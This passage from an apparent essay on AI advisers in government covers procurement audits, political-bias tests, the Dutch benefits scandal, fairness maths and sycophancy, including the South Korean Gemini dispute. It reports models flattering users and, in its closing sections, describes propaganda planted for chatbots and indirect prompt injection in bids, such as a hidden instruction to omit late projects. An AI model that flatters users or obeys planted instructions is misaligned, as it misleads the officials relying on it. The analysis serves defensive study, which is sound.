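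Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested human auditing in about 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads. Some villages learned that government auditors would certainly come, when the usual chance of an audit was about 4%. Engineers then dug into the finished roads to estimate what the materials had really cost. Guaranteeing an audit reduced the share of spending that was missing by about eight percentage points, but a substantial part was still missing. An AI tool that targeted audits perfectly would probably not do much better unless punishment also became more likely, because these villages were already certain to be inspected.

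### Did AI fail, or has nobody tried it?

Governments fighting corruption have not yet let an AI make the decisions. Diella has not awarded contracts, and Alice, Dozorro and Zero Trust all left the decisions to people. Diella's first year is therefore no evidence about how honestly an AI governor would award a road contract. Some critics still think Albania has already shown that AI can't clean up a corrupt state. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls Diella a smokescreen for a scheme to embezzle money. This goes further than the evidence, since prosecutors have not accused anyone of using Diella to steal.

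It is a weak defence of the idea, though. A government has to build the system, put someone in charge of it and accept results that hurt its friends, and the Albanian and Chinese projects ran into trouble at those steps. A proposal that works only once the agency running it is honest doesn't offer much to a country with corrupt agencies.

But weak institutions may also have more to gain from limiting officials' freedom. *Public Procurement in Law and Practice* (Bosio, Djankov, Glaeser and Shleifer, 2022) compared procurement in 187 countries and found that stricter laws were associated with better results only where the public sector had low capacity. This is a correlation, and low capacity is not the same as corruption, but it is evidence against the claim that such reforms can work only in well-run states.

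Albania could find out more before 2027 at little cost. The new system and a committee could separately rank the bids in ordinary tenders, with neither ranking shared until both were final. Auditors from outside AKSHI and the purchasing body would then examine the tenders where the rankings differed, and check a random sample of the rest in case both had picked the same wrong firm.

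## Bias in AI systems compared with bias in officials

An AI system that nobody has bribed or tampered with can still be unfair, because bias can arise without a motive. The system may have a political slant, such as recommending public over private childcare whenever the evidence is mixed. It may also treat groups unequally, such as by flagging more immigrants' benefit claims as fraud than their records justify. Voters may choose a politician because of a political slant, so slant is mainly a fault in civil servants and in AI systems that should serve whoever wins. Unequal treatment, however, is wrong in anyone who holds public power.

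### How bias gets into a model

Some of the bias in AI systems comes from the training text. Ceren Budak, a professor at the University of Michigan, points out in Schaul's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) that this text tends to reflect the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic people. The text also contains prejudices that a model can pick up. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave language models short texts in African American English and standard American English, and asked what job the writer might have. The models matched African American English with less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical trials, convicted its speakers more often.

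Fine-tuning on human ratings had taught the models to speak well of Black people when asked about them directly, but it had not removed the judgements based on dialect. The newest model in that test was GPT-4, which is now old. Ratings may also add a political slant. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 18 models preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump, and did so more strongly after fine-tuning. It also cites evidence that training a model to be truthful can make it lean left, so the raters' politics may not be the whole explanation.

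Developers can change an AI system's bias most quickly through its instructions. Anthropic tells Claude in its system prompt to be even-handed, and Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports that such instructions can make a substantial difference but are not foolproof. An owner can also use instructions to add a slant on purpose. A list of risk factors that includes nationality may be enough to cause unequal treatment.

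### Three ways to measure political slant

The simplest way to measure a model's political bias is to give it a political questionnaire written for people. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave three of these to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and all six scored left of centre on each. On 1,540 questions from US opinion surveys, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 57% to 63% of the time. But the models moved right of centre when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, so the scores partly measure agreement with whoever asks. Chatterjee (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, ran 300 variants of the Political Compass Test and found that the instructions, the language and the answer format all strongly influenced the result.

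Questionnaires also bear little resemblance to how people use chatbots. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) examined 4.3 million conversations and found political content in 3.9% of them. Most users in those conversations wanted information, a draft or help with a document, as a ministry would.

Paired prompts come closer to this kind of work. The tester makes the same request from two opposing sides, such as an essay defending Democratic healthcare policy and another defending Republican policy, and compares the answers. Anthropic used 1,350 such pairs. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score for even-handedness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, and GPT-5 agreed with its grades 92% of the time, compared with 85% agreement in a similar exercise with human graders. The models grade consistently,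 but this could be because they have the same blind spots.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a related test of about 500 questions, which cover 100 topics in five wordings each, ranging from angry liberal to angry conservative. GPT-5 checks the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without a good reason. OpenAI's models showed little bias on calm questions and moderate bias on angry ones. Angry liberal questions had a larger effect than angry conservative ones.

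A third method is to ask voters. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) put 30 political questions to 24 models and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the answers. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-wing slant in nearly all the models' answers, according to Harrison's *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025). The perceived slant was strongest in OpenAI's models, four times as strong as in Google's. Hall writes in *AI's Political Architecture* (2025) that Grok came out furthest left when the team repeated the exercise with models from late summer 2025. Supporters of both parties rated answers without a slant highest for quality.

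Hall prefers this method because companies shouldn't grade themselves, and because AI graders often disagree with the public about what is slanted. But voters can mistake an accurate answer for a partisan one. Their idea of the political middle is also specific to one country and will change over time.

### What the newest tests found

Different tests of political bias can give very different results for the same company's models. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed any sign of political bias. Schaul reported that when the *Washington Post* asked OpenAI's model more than two dozen political questions in June 2026, 80% of the answers contained only left-leaning arguments.

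The gap between OpenAI's figure and the *Post*'s comes partly from what each counted. OpenAI's figure covers all responses, most of which have nothing to do with politics. If about 4% of them are political, the share Zu found for conversations, up to one political answer in 400 could be biased, which is still very few. The *Post* limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room to give both sides, and OpenAI said it could not reproduce the findings. But the word limit can't fully explain them, because Google's Gemini gave both sides in more than 90% of its answers under the same limit. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 57% and gave only left-leaning arguments in the other 43%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

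The results also depend on how strict the grader is. Phan and colleagues scored models on 50 pairs of opposing topics and deducted points for subtler differences, such as adding caveats to only one side. In one example, GPT-5.5 gave a long list of charges when asked to attack Christianity, but when asked to attack Islam, it refused to make a "blanket attack" and offered a narrower critique.

| Test | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
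|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, even-handedness, 2025 | GPT-5: 89% | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 97% | Grok 4: 96% |
| Phan and colleagues, Anthropic's prompts, 2026 | GPT-5.5: 90% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 91% | Grok 4.3: 53% |
| Phan and colleagues, stricter scoring, 2026 | GPT-5.5: 57% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 57% | Grok 4.3: 48% |

Grok's drop from 96% to 53% may partly reflect different settings, since Anthropic tested Grok 4 with its system prompt. But Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that Grok was the only one of seven chatbots that changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted.

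In October 2026 the research studio Convovo asked two newer models whom to vote for in almost 500 US races, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97% of its answers and Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92%, according to Сизов's *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (2026). These percentages exclude refusals, which made up 313 of GPT's 1,437 answers and 375 of Grok's (林, *AI也有政黨傾向？*, 2026). The ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps declined to answer the same question, but Convovo had used the developers' interface, through which companies build models into their own products. A ministry would probably connect to a model in the same way, so the apps' refusals offer little reassurance about how its model would respond.

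The models' leftward lean can disappear outside the United States. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) had six models write 148,302 Swedish texts on 107 policy proposals before Sweden's September election. It then compared the texts with the positions of the eight parties in parliament. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but none was significantly closer to one party than to another. Grok differed most from the other models, on migration, crime and gender. An answer that puts a model on the left in the United States, such as support for public health insurance, is an ordinary opinion in Sweden.

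Most models therefore seem to lean moderately left by American standards, though how far depends on the test. Neutrality also has drawbacks. Gemini gave both sides even when the *Post* asked whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. When Phan and colleagues added Anthropic's instructions on even-handedness to Claude models, their answers became more balanced, but less helpful by about the same amount. A minister who asks whether to raise a tax may get a balanced list of arguments and no advice.

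### The Dutch childcare benefits case

Besides slanting the political advice a government receives, a biased AI system can affect people directly by treating them unequally. The best-known example is from the Netherlands, where parents can claim an allowance that pays part of their childcare costs. In 2013 the tax authority began using a model, trained on past applications marked as correct or incorrect, to give each application a risk score. Officials then checked the highest-scoring applications by hand. One risk factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, so two parents with the same income and the same childcare could get different scores.

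The officials formally made every decision, but Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) points out that they were not told why an application had a high score. They had a parent's file and a warning, but no way to check whether the warning made sense.

The model only selected people for checks, and most of the harm came from officials' later decisions. If parents could not prove they had paid their small share of the costs, the tax authority often demanded the whole year's allowance back, which could come to tens of thousands of euros. The courts accepted this practice until 2019. Tens of thousands of parents were affected, and some lost their homes. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for how it had used nationality.

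Officials also discriminated without using the model. After signs of fraud among some Ghanaian applicants, staff searched the records for everyone with Ghanaian nationality. The software automatically applied a similar bias to every application, and the risk score made that bias look like a technical finding.

Deleting nationality from the list of factors would not have been enough, because a model can often infer it from other data, such as an address or a recent date of arrival. The training examples can also reflect officials' past suspicions. If officials used to check immigrants twice as often as other people, they found more of the immigrants' mistakes, and a model trained on those files will rate immigrants as riskier even if both groups make mistakes equally often.

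### Why fairness measures conflict

A government that wants to treat groups equally has to decide what should be equal. Suppose an agency flags benefit claims as fraudulent. It usually can't make a flag equally reliable in every group and also give honest people in every group the same chance of being falsely accused.

Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed this with a short formula. A group's base rate, r, is the share of its claims that are really fraudulent. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent, and FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of fraudulent claims that the system misses. The false positive rate is the share of honest claimants it flags:

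false positive rate = (r / (1 − r)) × ((1 − PPV) / PPV) × (1 − FNR)

A hypothetical system checks two groups of 1,000 claimants for fraud and works equally well for both. In each group, it catches 80% of the fraud (FNR = 0.2), and 80% of its flags are correct (PPV = 0.8).

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 100 (r = 10%) | 300 (r = 30%) |
| Fraudulent claims caught | 80 | 240 |
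| Total flags, 80% of them correct | 100 | 300 |
| Honest claimants flagged | 20 of 900 | 60 of 700 |
| False positive rate | 2.2% | 8.6% |

An honest person in group B is almost four times as likely to be flagged as an honest person in group A, although a flag is equally reliable in both groups. The agency could bring group B's rate down to 2.2% by requiring stronger evidence before it flags that group's claims, but it would then miss more of the group's fraud, and flags would no longer be equally reliable. This conflict disappears only if fraud is equally common in both groups or the system makes no mistakes.

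The main disagreement over COMPAS, a program that US courts used to predict reoffending, was about how to measure racial bias. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported, largely correctly, that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were about twice as likely as white people to have been rated high-risk. The company behind the program replied, also largely correctly, that Black and white defendants with the same score were roughly equally likely to reoffend.

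The formula also applies to human tax inspectors, so they face the same conflict. Without records of who was flagged and why, nobody can see how an inspector has resolved it. A government that uses software has to resolve it in advance and can publish its choice. It should also examine where the base rate r came from, because a rate taken from biased checks will make group B look more dishonest than it is.

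### How fair and consistent are officials?

Some of the strongest evidence in favour of algorithms comes from bail hearings, where a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. For *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a model on several hundred thousand New York City cases from between 2008 and 2013. New York's judges were supposed to consider only whether a defendant would return to court.

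Comparing the model with judges is difficult because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. The researchers got around this by comparing lenient and strict judges who saw similar defendants. Starting with the people lenient judges had released, they had the model jail the riskiest until as many were jailed as under a strict judge, then compared the results with the strict judges' own. In their simulation, the model could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without more missed court dates. It could do this while reducing racial disparities in jailing. The judges had released almost half of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%.

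These gains were simulated, and results in real courts have been less encouraging. Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score in 2011. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Megan Stevenson (2018) found that judges there changed their decisions at first but gradually returned to their old habits. Releases rose only slightly, and missed court dates and new crimes did not fall. New York City introduced a new risk score in 2019, but its judges can ignore it.

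Judges also disagree with each other about the same case. In a 1974 study by Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge, 50 US federal judges read the same 20 case files and proposed sentences. For one extortionist, the proposals ranged from three years in prison to twenty years and a $65,000 fine. Real cases show similar gaps. In the Miami immigration court, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%, according to *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007). (The popular finding that Israeli judges refuse parole more often just before lunch is weaker evidence, because prisoners without a lawyer tended to come last in each session.)

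The same official can also show both political slant and unequal treatment. Cohen and Yang (2019), in *Judicial Politics and Sentencing Decisions*, studied more than half a million US defendants. They found that the gap in sentence length between Black and similar non-Black defendants was three months larger under judges appointed by Republican presidents than under those appointed by Democrats.

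A bail model like the one in New York gives the same score to the same file every time. A language model can answer the same question differently when asked twice, and a change in wording can move the answer further, as Chatterjee found with the Political Compass Test. A ministry that wants consistency can use a language model to extract facts from each file and a fixed formula to score them.

### When every office uses the same model

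Inconsistency is unfair to the person who gets the harsh judge, but it also lets different officials' mistakes partly cancel out. Suppose 100 local offices each estimate a typical family's childcare costs so that the government can set the allowance. Each estimate is typically €10 a week too high or too low. Call this typical error s, so the variance of one office's error is s². Let c be the correlation between any two offices' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

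The average of n estimates contains n individual errors and n(n − 1) pairings between different offices, each with a covariance of c × s². Adding these up and dividing by n² gives

variance of the average error = s² × (c + (1 − c) / n)

With s = 10, n = 100 and c = 0.1, the variance is 100 × (0.1 + 0.009), or 10.9, and the typical error of the average is its square root, about €3.30. If all 100 offices use the same model and it is as accurate as a single official, c is 1 and the typical error stays at €10. To match the officials' average, the model's typical error would have to be about a third of a single official's.

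Buying AI systems from several companies helps less when the systems share biases. Bruinsma and colleagues found that Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral took similar positions on Swedish issues, probably because they learned from much of the same text. If five models were each typically off by €10 and their errors had a correlation of 0.8, their average would still typically be off by about €9.20.

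But averages matter mostly for policies and budgets. A family whose claim goes to one office gets that office's error, even if errors cancel out across the country, so any model with a typical error below €10 is an improvement for this family. The family is worse off with the model only if it needs a second opinion. If three offices each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing a claim, all three will refuse one family in a thousand, compared with one in ten if they share a model that has the same error rate and gives the same answer each time.

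The best argument for using AI despite its biases is that one model is much easier to correct than a hundred officials. An auditor can submit 10,000 invented claims that differ only in the applicant's nationality, and one correction to the model then changes the decisions in every office. Phan and colleagues argue that language models are easier to debias than people because developers can train them directly to treat both sides of a comparison alike. With about 1,000 training prompts, they raised a small model's average score on their strict test of equal treatment from 36% to 78%. Before this training, the model's choices in hypothetical trade-offs implied that the lives of every non-white group were worth less than those of white people. Afterwards, the implied values were much closer to equal, although the training had targeted political slant.

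This advantage depends on someone running the tests and on the agency accepting the results. The Dutch tax authority had a single model and could have compared its scores for citizens and non-citizens at any time, but it used the model for years before the data protection authority investigated.

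## How a leader's question shapes the AI's answer

Language models adjust their answers to the person asking, in addition to any political slant they show to everyone. Two politicians can ask the same model about the same dispute and each get an answer that supports their side, as happened in South Korea in October 2026.

### Gemini in South Korean politics

On 20 October Kim Ji-yong, the first head of South Korea's new Serious Crimes Investigation Agency, sat in on a cabinet meeting chaired by President Lee Jae Myung. The opposition objected that Kim should keep his distance because the agency might one day have to investigate the president or his ministers. Lee's own trials on corruption allegations have been on hold since he took office. Lee's invitation to Kim also broke with custom. According to the newspaper Chosun Ilbo, no prosecutor general had attended the cabinet in the previous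 25 years, and police chiefs had done so only three times.

The next day Lee published a post headed "I asked Gemini". The answer from Google's model called the objection sophistry and listed legal provisions against it. Opposition politicians then asked Gemini their own questions, as Yi recounts in *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (2026). Kim Jae-won of the People Power Party received the answer that attendance could make the agency look less independent. His colleague Yoon Sang-hyun told a parliamentary hearing that Gemini had found regular attendance inappropriate. Na Kyung-won, of the same party, posted another critical answer and accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question". The party's leader asked whether Lee's trials should resume and reported that Gemini had answered "of course". Lee Jun-seok, from a smaller party, asked, "why not just replace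 the president with Gemini?"

Lee's office replied that he had only checked facts about the law and had not asked an AI how to govern. His spokesman added that Lee had already made the same argument at a cabinet meeting on 13 October, according to Segye Ilbo.

### Why the answers differed

The office's defence is half right. According to the news site NewsTomato, the law on government organisation lets the prime minister designate heads of important agencies to attend cabinet meetings and speak about their own work, so attendance looks lawful, and anyone can check this in the statute. But the critics mainly complained that attendance was unwise, which can't be settled by consulting a statute. Lee's answer about the president's powers and Kim Jae-won's answer about public trust could both be correct.

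Even the answer Chosun Ilbo got is compatible with the one Lee got. The newspaper asked whether it was right to have the chiefs attend, and Gemini replied that in principle they do not sit in. The chiefs may have no automatic seat but still be eligible for an invitation.

The word "sophistry" is harder to explain this way, because it is a judgment of the critics, not a legal fact. Lee's question may have described their position in hostile terms. His earlier conversations may also have influenced the answer, since chatbots can draw on a user's history if the settings allow it. Lee had said in April that he often used Gemini, according to Asia Business Daily's *President Lee*. The word may also have appeared by chance. In *Stop saying these things about AI* (2026), Lim, a Korea Herald columnist, points out that changing the premise, switching models or asking at another hour can reverse the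 conclusion.

Someone with Lee's exact question and access to his account could distinguish between these explanations by changing one thing at a time. They would need to run each version perhaps twenty times to see how much the answers vary when nothing changes.

| What the tester changes | What stays the same | What a consistent difference would show |
|---|---|---|
| "Is it lawful?" becomes "Is it wise?" | Neutral wording, new account | The politicians asked different questions |
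| Neutral wording becomes hostile wording | The question, new account | Framing changed the answer |
| New account becomes Lee's account | The exact wording | The user's history changed the answer |

*Framing the Narrative* (2026) describes a test of how a question shapes a model's answer, which separates loaded terms, political premises and background information about the user. One of these could change a model's answer while another does not.

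The politicians also chose which answers to post. Suppose a model sides with the president in 30% of runs. Someone who asks five times has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of getting at least one favourable answer. A single posted answer is therefore weak evidence of what the model usually produces, even if the question was fair.

### How a model learns to agree

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the person who asks. The usual explanation starts with the human ratings used in fine-tuning. For example, a user might write that a new road will pay for itself within five years and ask for comments. A rater compares two answers, one that agrees and one that points out that traffic is too light. If the rater can't check the traffic figures, the agreeable answer may sound better. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers raters prefer, and adjust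 the language model so that its answers get high scores from the reward model.

A slight preference among raters can become a strong habit in the model. In the standard method, the reward model gives each answer a score r, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores:

chance of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If raters choose the agreeable answer 60% of the time, the difference in reward between the two answers is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. Training then multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by e^(0.41 / β), where β controls how closely the model must stick to its earlier behaviour. When β is 0.1, a common choice, the odds rise about 58-fold. A model that used to agree half the time would agree 98% of the time if training ran to completion.

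That calculation shows what ratings could do, but *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) suggests that much of the sycophancy is present before models are trained on ratings. The study tested three open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. Before preference training, developers fine-tune a model on example conversations written to show it how to answer. On all three tests, the models already had at least 92% as much sycophancy after this step as they did after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

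These models are small, and AI systems rather than people supplied many of the preference judgements, so the result does not rule out human ratings as a cause of flattery in commercial models. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering, and said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up ratings was one likely cause. But if Yang and colleagues are right, a government that wants a less agreeable adviser would need someone to go through the example conversations as well as stricter raters.

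### How often current models agree

For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 60 messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including those behind the main chatbots in September 2026. Each message described a decision, such as how much money to invest in shares, and which way the user was leaning. All 102 models gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The researchers found no sign that newer models have become better or worse in this respect since 2024.

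Models agree with users more often when users argue for their views. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) covers 38 contested topics, including the death penalty and gun access. Llama 4 Maverick was sycophantic on 13 topics when users asked directly and on 36 when they debated with it. Models also differed widely under direct questioning, with Claude Haiku 4.5 sycophantic on two topics and Mistral Large 3 on 30. Arguing is part of a politician's job, and a minister who spends ten minutes defending a plan to a chatbot will probably get it to agree.

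### What flattering advice does to people

Keren Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist who studies how leaders judge their adversaries, warned in *TIME* in November 2026 that AI repeats leaders' own assumptions back to them. If so, chatbots should make people more extreme. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this on 1,510 Americans, who each made ten decisions from a set of 30. Participants first said which way they leaned. Then they either decided alone, talked to an ordinary chatbot for about three minutes, or talked to one instructed to make them feel confident in that leaning.

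The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet the gap between the choices of people with opposite leanings was 0.22 standard deviations smaller than without AI, a reduction of about a fifth. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% expected the gap to grow. With the more flattering chatbot, the share of supporting considerations rose to 77%, and the gap was about the same as without AI.

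The likely reason is that 38% of the ordinary chatbot's considerations went against the participant's first leaning, and some were new to them. People who are used to chatbots may also discount the flattery, since those who used AI at least weekly moved further from their first leaning than those who rarely used it. Participants did not want more flattery, as they rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful.

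Other experiments are less reassuring, though they tested a different question. Conlon and Schwardmann cite one by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, in which people were less willing to repair a quarrel after talking to a flattering AI than after talking to one told not to flatter. That comparison does not show whether an ordinary chatbot is worse than no chatbot. In another experiment, by Rathje and colleagues, standard models did not change attitudes to four divisive political issues, while those told to flatter or disagree sometimes did.

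So Yarhi-Milo's warning is too strong for ordinary users, but it may still hold for leaders. The participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment had only a leaning and no audience, and in many tasks they earned money for a good decision. Lee, by contrast, had defended his position in public a week before he posted Gemini's answer. Someone who has done that is looking for support and can skip the 38%.

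### Human yes-men

People flattered leaders long before chatbots existed. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), the economist Canice Prendergast explained why even a capable subordinate may tell the boss what the boss wants to hear. Suppose a minister asks an engineer what a forty-kilometre road will cost. The minister can't know the true cost in advance, and can only judge the engineer's work by comparing it with the minister's own estimate. An engineer who wants a promotion therefore tries to predict that estimate.

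Suppose the engineer's study gives €200 million, but the minister has hinted at €160 million. If the hint is vague, the best figure to report for the engineer's career is somewhere in between, perhaps €180 million. If the minister has named the figure outright, the best figure to report is €160 million, and the study has no effect on the report. The minister could remove the temptation by paying and promoting the engineer regardless of the report, but then the engineer would have little reason to do a careful study. Prendergast argues that rewards for good work also reward conformity whenever the boss can't check the truth.

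The rater who can't check the traffic figures is in the same position as this minister, and the AI is in the same position as the engineer. Prendergast's model also suggests that the minister can get an honest report by not revealing an opinion first. If the engineer doesn't know what the minister thinks, the engineer's best guess at the minister's estimate is the result of the engineer's own study, so reporting that result honestly is also safe.

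Human flattery affects leaders' decisions. Park, Westphal and Stern found in *Set up for a Fall* (2011) that chief executives who received more flattery and agreement rated their own strategic judgement more highly, and were less likely to change strategy when their company did badly. Nobody has tested ministers' aides and chatbots on the same questions, so it is unclear which flatter more. An aide may flatter to protect a career, but can also resign, leak or lose patience. According to iNews24, when Lee posted Gemini's answer, Lee Ki-in, another opposition politician, asked where the aides had gone, leaving only the president and a chat window. One clear advantage of a chatbot is that a minister can open a new conversation with a model that has never seen an earlier hint, but can't make an aide forget one.

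### Following advice too much, or only when it suits

The harm a sycophantic answer does depends on how the leader responds to it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Selective adherence is the tendency to follow advice mainly when it fits what one already believes.

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people follow algorithms more than human experts, and whether they follow advice more often when it matches a stereotype. In three experiments in the Netherlands, participants made simulated personnel decisions about schoolteachers. They received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with some evidence that contradicted it. The 605 participants in the first experiment did not follow the algorithm more than the expert.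 Neither did the 904 in the second, but they followed advice from either source more often when it matched a group stereotype. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither effect. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which may have made officials more careful about discrimination.

Later work supports selective adherence in a broader sense. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave 124 Dutch police officers recommendations from an AI system, and the officers trusted and followed those that agreed with their own first judgement. Explaining the recommendations made no difference. Automation bias seems to depend more on the person. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew a little about AI relied on it too much, those who knew nothing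 about it slightly distrusted it, and those who knew a lot were in between.

The predictions in these experiments did not change to suit the reader. With a language model, the two problems can reinforce each other. The model's answer leans towards the minister's view, and the minister then believes the answer because it matches that view. Requiring a human to approve every AI recommendation offers little protection here, since the human is the source of the error.

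### Asking from both sides

A minister's office can check for this in less than an hour. For the Korean dispute, it might work as follows.

1. Separate the legal question from the political one. "Does the law allow the head of an investigating agency to attend cabinet meetings?" has an answer in the statute, and someone should read the statute.
2. Write the political question twice, once as a supporter of attendance would ask it and once as an opponent would, with the same facts and equally strong wording. Leave out the president's name, party and office.
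3. Put each version to the model several times in new conversations, with memory and personalisation switched off.
4. Repeat this with several independent models.
5. Compare the conclusions, and look up the sources behind them.

An aide who doesn't know which answer the minister hopes for should write the questions, so that the wording doesn't hint at that answer to the AI. Prendergast's engineer is likewise more honest without a hint.

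Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who works on AI governance, gives similar advice in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* (2026). For anything that isn't quick and easy, she tries several independent models, preferably from different countries, much as she would ask colleagues from different fields. She also warns that a chatbot's answer may not come from the source it names, so the user has to read the source to check that it supports the claim.

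If the model's conclusion changes depending on which side asks, the minister should ignore it, though the arguments from both versions may still be useful. If the conclusion stays the same, sycophancy probably didn't cause it, but it can still be wrong, since models from different companies share many of their biases.

Leaders who cite a model in public could publish the full question, the model's name and its settings. An opponent who suspects the question was biased could then reword it more fairly, ask the same model again and post the result. Bryson does this on a small scale by printing the prompt and the name of the software next to an AI-generated image on her slides.

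## How outsiders could mislead an AI adviser

A minister can ask a neutral question and still get bad advice if someone has tampered with what the model reads. Suppose the ministry asks its AI adviser which of five firms should build the forty-kilometre road. A developer has already trained the model on an enormous amount of web text. The system now searches the web for news about the firms and loads their bids. The model then compares the bids with the ministry's criteria and ranks the firms, giving reasons.

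An outsider can mislead an AI adviser without access to the system, a bribe or help from an insider. They can publish web pages for the adviser's search to find, hide instructions to the model in a bid, or place text where a developer will collect it for training. A bidder can also legally write its bid to suit the model.

### Propaganda written for chatbots

The best-known case of planting is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Few people read the sites, and The Decoder reported that one had fewer than 1,000 daily visitors. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

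A month later NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network. The chatbots repeated the false story in 33.5% of their answers, debunked it in 48.2% and were inconclusive in the rest. But 15 stories is a small sample. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions came from the propaganda, and the share was even lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

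An average over thousands of questions can hide weak spots, though. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) focuses on claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media hardly cover. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated such claims in about 70% of 128 answers. Mistral presented the claims it repeated as true 48% of the time, and Claude did so 28% of the time. Russia had not taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, but when Mistral was asked eight times whether it had, the answers ranged from "no evidence" to a plain yes.

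The language of a question also affects which sources AI assistants cite. In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) examined 18,263 answers from four assistants during Latvia's parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6% of their answers in Russian, 9.8% of those in English and 4.0% of those in Latvian. Only 1% of those citations were to the Pravda network. Most were to openly Russian state media and institutions, and the answers were generally factual. The assistants' ordinary way of choosing sources seems to explain more of these citations than covert planting does.

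A ministry awarding contracts should give GDI's result more weight than the reassuring average. Thousands of reliable pages discuss the war in Ukraine, but there may be none on whether a mid-sized construction firm finished a bridge on time in 2023. A rival firm could set up a plausible trade-news site and become the AI adviser's only source on that question.

Blocking known bad sites is only a partial defence. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, those sites appeared in the search results for only one answer, down from 30 of 34. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim did not clearly change, perhaps because other sites had repeated it. A ministry could instead limit the search to court records and official registers, which are much harder to fake than a news site, but its adviser would then miss genuine reporting about the firms.

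### Instructions hidden in a bid

When a ministry uses a language model to summarize firms' bids, the model receives the ministry's instructions and the bids as one stream of text, and it can follow a sentence in a bid as if it were one of those instructions. A dishonest bidder might exploit this by adding a sentence that tells the model to leave the firm's late projects out of the summary. Researchers call this kind of attack indirect prompt injection.

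*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts at such attacks against 13 models from 2025. An attempt counted as a success only if the model did something harmful and its final answer gave no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asked for urgent emails, and a planted message made the model mark a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some attack strategies worked across several companies' models.

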